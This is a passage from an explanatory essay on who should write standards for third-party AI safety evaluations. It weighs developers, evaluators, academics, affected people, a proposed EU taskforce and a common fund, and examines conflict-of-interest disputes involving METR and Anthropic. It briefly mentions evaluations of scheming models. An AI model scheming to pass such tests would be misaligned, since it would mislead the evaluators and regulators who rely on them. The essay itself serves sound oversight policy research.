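| Academics | Strong on measurement, weaker on unreleased models | Fairly good, apart from industry grants | Also specialists | Slow |
| Affected people | Know the harm, but rarely the testing | Good | Best, if somebody chooses them well | Slow, since many need training |
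| Government institutes | Good, and can use classified information | Free of developers, but not of ministers | Indirect, through elections | Varies with politics and budgets |
| Mixed bodies | Broadest | Depends on who has the votes | Broad | Usually slowest |

The best reason to let developers set the standards is that they know their models and can act at once. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic was also developing three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, but it can require redactions from those in the upper two, who may challenge them in public. The tiers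 seem sensible, but Anthropic decides who belongs in which. It put SecureBio in the lowest, although SecureBio's principles give SecureBio control over what its reports say.

Evaluators have worked with several developers, so they know which conditions matter. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and cut its plans to fit, but then got four, according to its own disclosure, cited by NPR. The disclosure adds that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. But evaluators may be less frank about a company they hope to work with again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says some of them tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

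Academics could bring stricter scientific habits. José Orallo, who researches AI at Cambridge, told Transformer that the science of evaluation was "non-existent", mostly because some people ignore the lessons of the past. The British institute drew on one such lesson when it compared tests of scheming models with animal studies of the 1970s, in which researchers eager to talk to apes read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using signs. An academic committee would probably insist on control conditions. But it would have more difficulty trying out its rules on unreleased models, and academics often ignore their own advice about statistics in peer-reviewed benchmark papers.

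### Dividing the work

Several bodies can share the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School report by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways of developing the tests themselves.

1. **A government institute builds the test.** This suits work that needs secrecy and distance from the companies, but it is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow.
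2. **An institute hires outside experts and builds the test with them.** The institute gains specialised skills and keeps oversight, at the price of more coordination.
3. **A public body, foundation or developer funds a third party to work independently.** Third parties can try experimental methods and repeat one another's work, but funders have less control over quality.
4. **The developer builds the test.** This is cheap and draws on the most expertise, but the developer has an interest in a test that its model will pass.

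Thurnherr and colleagues offer nine criteria for deciding who should develop a given test. They use them to ask first which organisations could develop it, and then which of those should. Four of the criteria concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the people building it want to prevent the harm. The other five concern the method, including its cost and how much access to the model the builders need.

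Who should set the standard can differ even within one subject, such as biological weapons. Outside biologists can write questions about troubleshooting a laboratory procedure without a security clearance, but a test that draws on secret data about existing engineered pathogens probably needs a government institute. The choice also depends on who has enough access to the model. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, criminals will be able to retrain the model, so the people who build the test must be able to retrain it too. Thurnherr and colleagues add that weights can leak, so it may be wise to test some closed models as if they were open.

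The criteria are useful, but they can conflict in the most dangerous cases. Suppose a new model is unexpectedly good at attacking power grids, and no adequate test exists. Urgency favours whoever can write a test fastest, which may well be the developer. The criterion about incentives favours a public body, because a developer with a launch date has priorities other than a good test. One solution would be for the developer to write the first test and for a public body to replace that test by a fixed date.

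The report is about who should build tests, but a standard also covers conditions such as time, payment and publication. The criterion about incentives applies best to these conditions. A developer may be the wrong body to decide how many days a tester gets, even if it should be the one to explain how to get the most out of its model.

### Who funds the evaluators, and where they used to work

Evaluators can offer to write those conditions only if they are independent themselves, and Joe Bak-Coleman, the critic of AEF-1, doubts that they are. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the funding and staffing of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between all three. Many of the charities belong to effective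 altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has put a lot of it into AI safety.

Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also worked for Longview Philanthropy, one of the charities in question. Bak-Coleman also cites Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. He asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the companies' environmental inspectors.

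METR's account of its funding confirms part of this. Its donors include pooled funds from Longview, the charity where Hedley worked. But METR also lists the British AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier companies, but the companies do give it a lot of free use of their models. METR said in one report that this free use, along with its access to unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of their staff.

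Bak-Coleman would reply that a charity in the middle doesn't remove the donor's interest. That is true, but he shows only that ties exist, without showing that they changed a finding. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have wanted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report, it expected Anthropic to change the public version. This is some evidence against capture, though outsiders can't see which criticisms an evaluator decided to leave out.

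### Checking the examples

In December Bak-Coleman gave three cases that the question about current employment in AEF-1's checklist does not cover. In one, an evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job at Anthropic.

- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him in its Frontier Risk Report. The report covered OpenAI, but its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job.
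- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o.

METR disclosed the job talks, but outside the checklist. Cunningham and Hewitt have both described their work for OpenAI on their own websites, and METR lists Cunningham among its staff. All three ties were therefore public, but a reader who relied on the checklist would have missed them. METR is honest in stating generally that its staff have personal relationships with AI company employees, but readers can't tell from that statement which conclusions to discount.

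Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 doesn't forbid control by a competitor. His example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he doesn't claim that it does.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a better test than the checklist. In a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, the policy has staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many outsiders who read about the job talks probably would, at least in the parts that this evaluator worked on. It's harder to say which way the bias would run. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so the finding might please investors as much as it alarmed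 regulators.

Readers of this assessment also had little chance to check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry. But when readers can see less evidence, they have to rely more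 on the evaluators' judgement, so a pending job offer matters more.

### Is anyone qualified who has no ties?

Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, offers the best defence of the evaluators. He told NPR that an evaluator needs expertise, and that people who have it will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. METR's recruiting supports his point. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR writes that it competes with frontier companies for staff because it has to hire people who might otherwise work there. She also says METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

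Bloomfield's argument is a reason not to ban past ties, but it isn't a reason to oppose disclosing them, which is most of what Bak-Coleman wants. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal *PNAS* makes authors declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The two main American heart associations also restrict voting when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a recent OpenAI employee build tests for OpenAI's models while colleagues decide what the results mean. This would sometimes be awkward in a field of a few dozen organisations. If four of a team's six members had recently left the developer, only two could write the conclusions.

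Bak-Coleman reports only one reply from the AI Evaluator Forum's side. After his first post, some people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1, which led to his second. The Forum's open letter came out two months before either post. The Forum's signatories want evaluators to "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest", which could cover a job offer, but the minimum rules they spell out concern ownership, other business and payment that depends on findings, not where staff used to work or hope to work next.

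Who wrote the standard helps explain this gap. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to AEF-1. There is no sign that anyone left out past jobs on purpose. But people tend to regard their own careers as normal, and a drafter who had not worked in AI safety would probably have thought to ask about recent employment. Evaluators could write most of a standard and leave the conflict-of-interest rules to someone else.

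### What affected people notice

In medicine, patients have changed what researchers measure. OMERACT is an international group that agrees on what trials of treatments for arthritis and similar diseases should record. In the early 1990s its experts settled on a core set of measures for rheumatoid arthritis, including swollen joints, pain and disability. In 2002 the group invited patients to its conference for the first time. They talked about fatigue, which many of them found as hard to live with as the pain. The core set didn't include it. Researchers then checked whether fatigue could be measured reliably, and in 2006 the conference agreed that trials should measure it wherever possible.

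The experts had been treating tired patients for decades and had chosen measures that mattered in the clinic. They would not have found what was missing through more statistical skill. The patients did not design the questionnaires.

The same division of labour could work for AI. A specialist might test a chatbot with a hundred separate questions about depression. Someone who relied on a chatbot while depressed might point out that the trouble came from talking to it every night for two months, which no single question would reveal. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024), by the organisers of the 2024 evaluation workshop, makes a similar point, crediting outside evaluators with perspectives that better reflect the many ways people use these systems.

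Users can't contribute equally to every standard. They have no special insight, for example, into how long a test for biological weapons should take. It is also hard to identify in advance the people a risk will affect, such as the patients of a hospital that will be attacked next year. A survey of the public can't replace their input. Roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced models, but their answers don't indicate what the tests should look for. For risks of this kind, the people who run hospitals and power grids may be the best available representatives.

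### A standards taskforce

Several proposals would combine these candidates. The most detailed one for writing standards is *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, most of whom were at the research organisation RAND. It proposes that the European Union set up a vetted group of independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. It also warns that a rigid standard could do harm because tests go out of date so quickly.

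The group would pursue four goals. Two, external validity and reproducibility, are familiar from the evidence view. Internal validity means that a result is correct for the test as it was run, not a product of chance or sloppy method. One study ran the same science benchmark ten times with the same settings and got results that varied, so a standard might specify how many runs a tester needs. Portability means that different institutions can run a test on their own equipment without rebuilding it, which makes it much easier for outsiders to check a developer's figures.

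Paskov and colleagues suggest two bodies under the EU AI Act that could host the taskforce. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts already has the job of helping to develop evaluation methods. The Advisory Forum has a wider membership, including a permanent seat for a European standards body that cooperates with ISO. The panel would probably write better technical rules, while the forum could more easily hear from people who aren't researchers.

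Paskov and colleagues link their proposal to a broader call for audit standards boards. The American audit board writes standards, inspects audit firms' work, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. An AI version could ask about job talks and past employers whether or not a checklist did, which would answer much of Bak-Coleman's criticism. But its inspectors would need to understand frontier models, so Bloomfield's problem would recur when the board hired them.

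### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that developers would pay into and that would choose and pay the assessors. The fund is mainly a way to pay for tests, but it would also end up setting standards, because it would have to decide which methods to approve and who qualifies as an independent assessor, for example on the basis of experience in red-teaming and good security. Evaluators would have to meet those conditions to get the money. Assessors would also rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

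Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants governments as well as companies to pay into a pool that funds evaluations. She compares the current arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 crash, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic, an AI developer, has also endorsed pooled funding.

A fund would help most with evaluators that rely on developers' fees. It would do less for METR, which takes no fees but still depends on developers for access. If Anthropic could refuse an assessor further access, the assessor would have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic no matter who paid it. The fund would therefore need a rule that members must admit whichever assessor it sends, and developers would probably resist that rule much more than the cost.

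### How an assessment system can go wrong

In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly built assessment system may miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than it protects the public. The Center, a digital rights group, is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bak-Coleman treats the Center as an exception to the pattern he describes.

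Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. A job applicant might reasonably assume the law protected her even if it didn't cover the tool that rejected her.

If the taskforce included only researchers, it might write excellent rules about sample sizes but overlook how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. The fund would miss causes of risk inside AI companies, such as bonuses for launching on time, if it paid only for tests of models. The Center's guidelines for policymakers recommend that audits examine such incentives. They also list the expertise a proper evaluation may need, from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy and mental health, but few evaluators have all of it. If passing a test protected developers in court, as an early version of California's SB 813 would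 have done, they would benefit greatly from an easy test.

Making assessments compulsory won't necessarily help. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center thinks organisations tend to do the minimum to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. They may both be right, because the minimum depends on who wrote the requirement. A developer that drafted it can comply by doing what it already does, but even grudging compliance might reveal something if biologists, hospital managers and people with no job prospects at the company helped write it.
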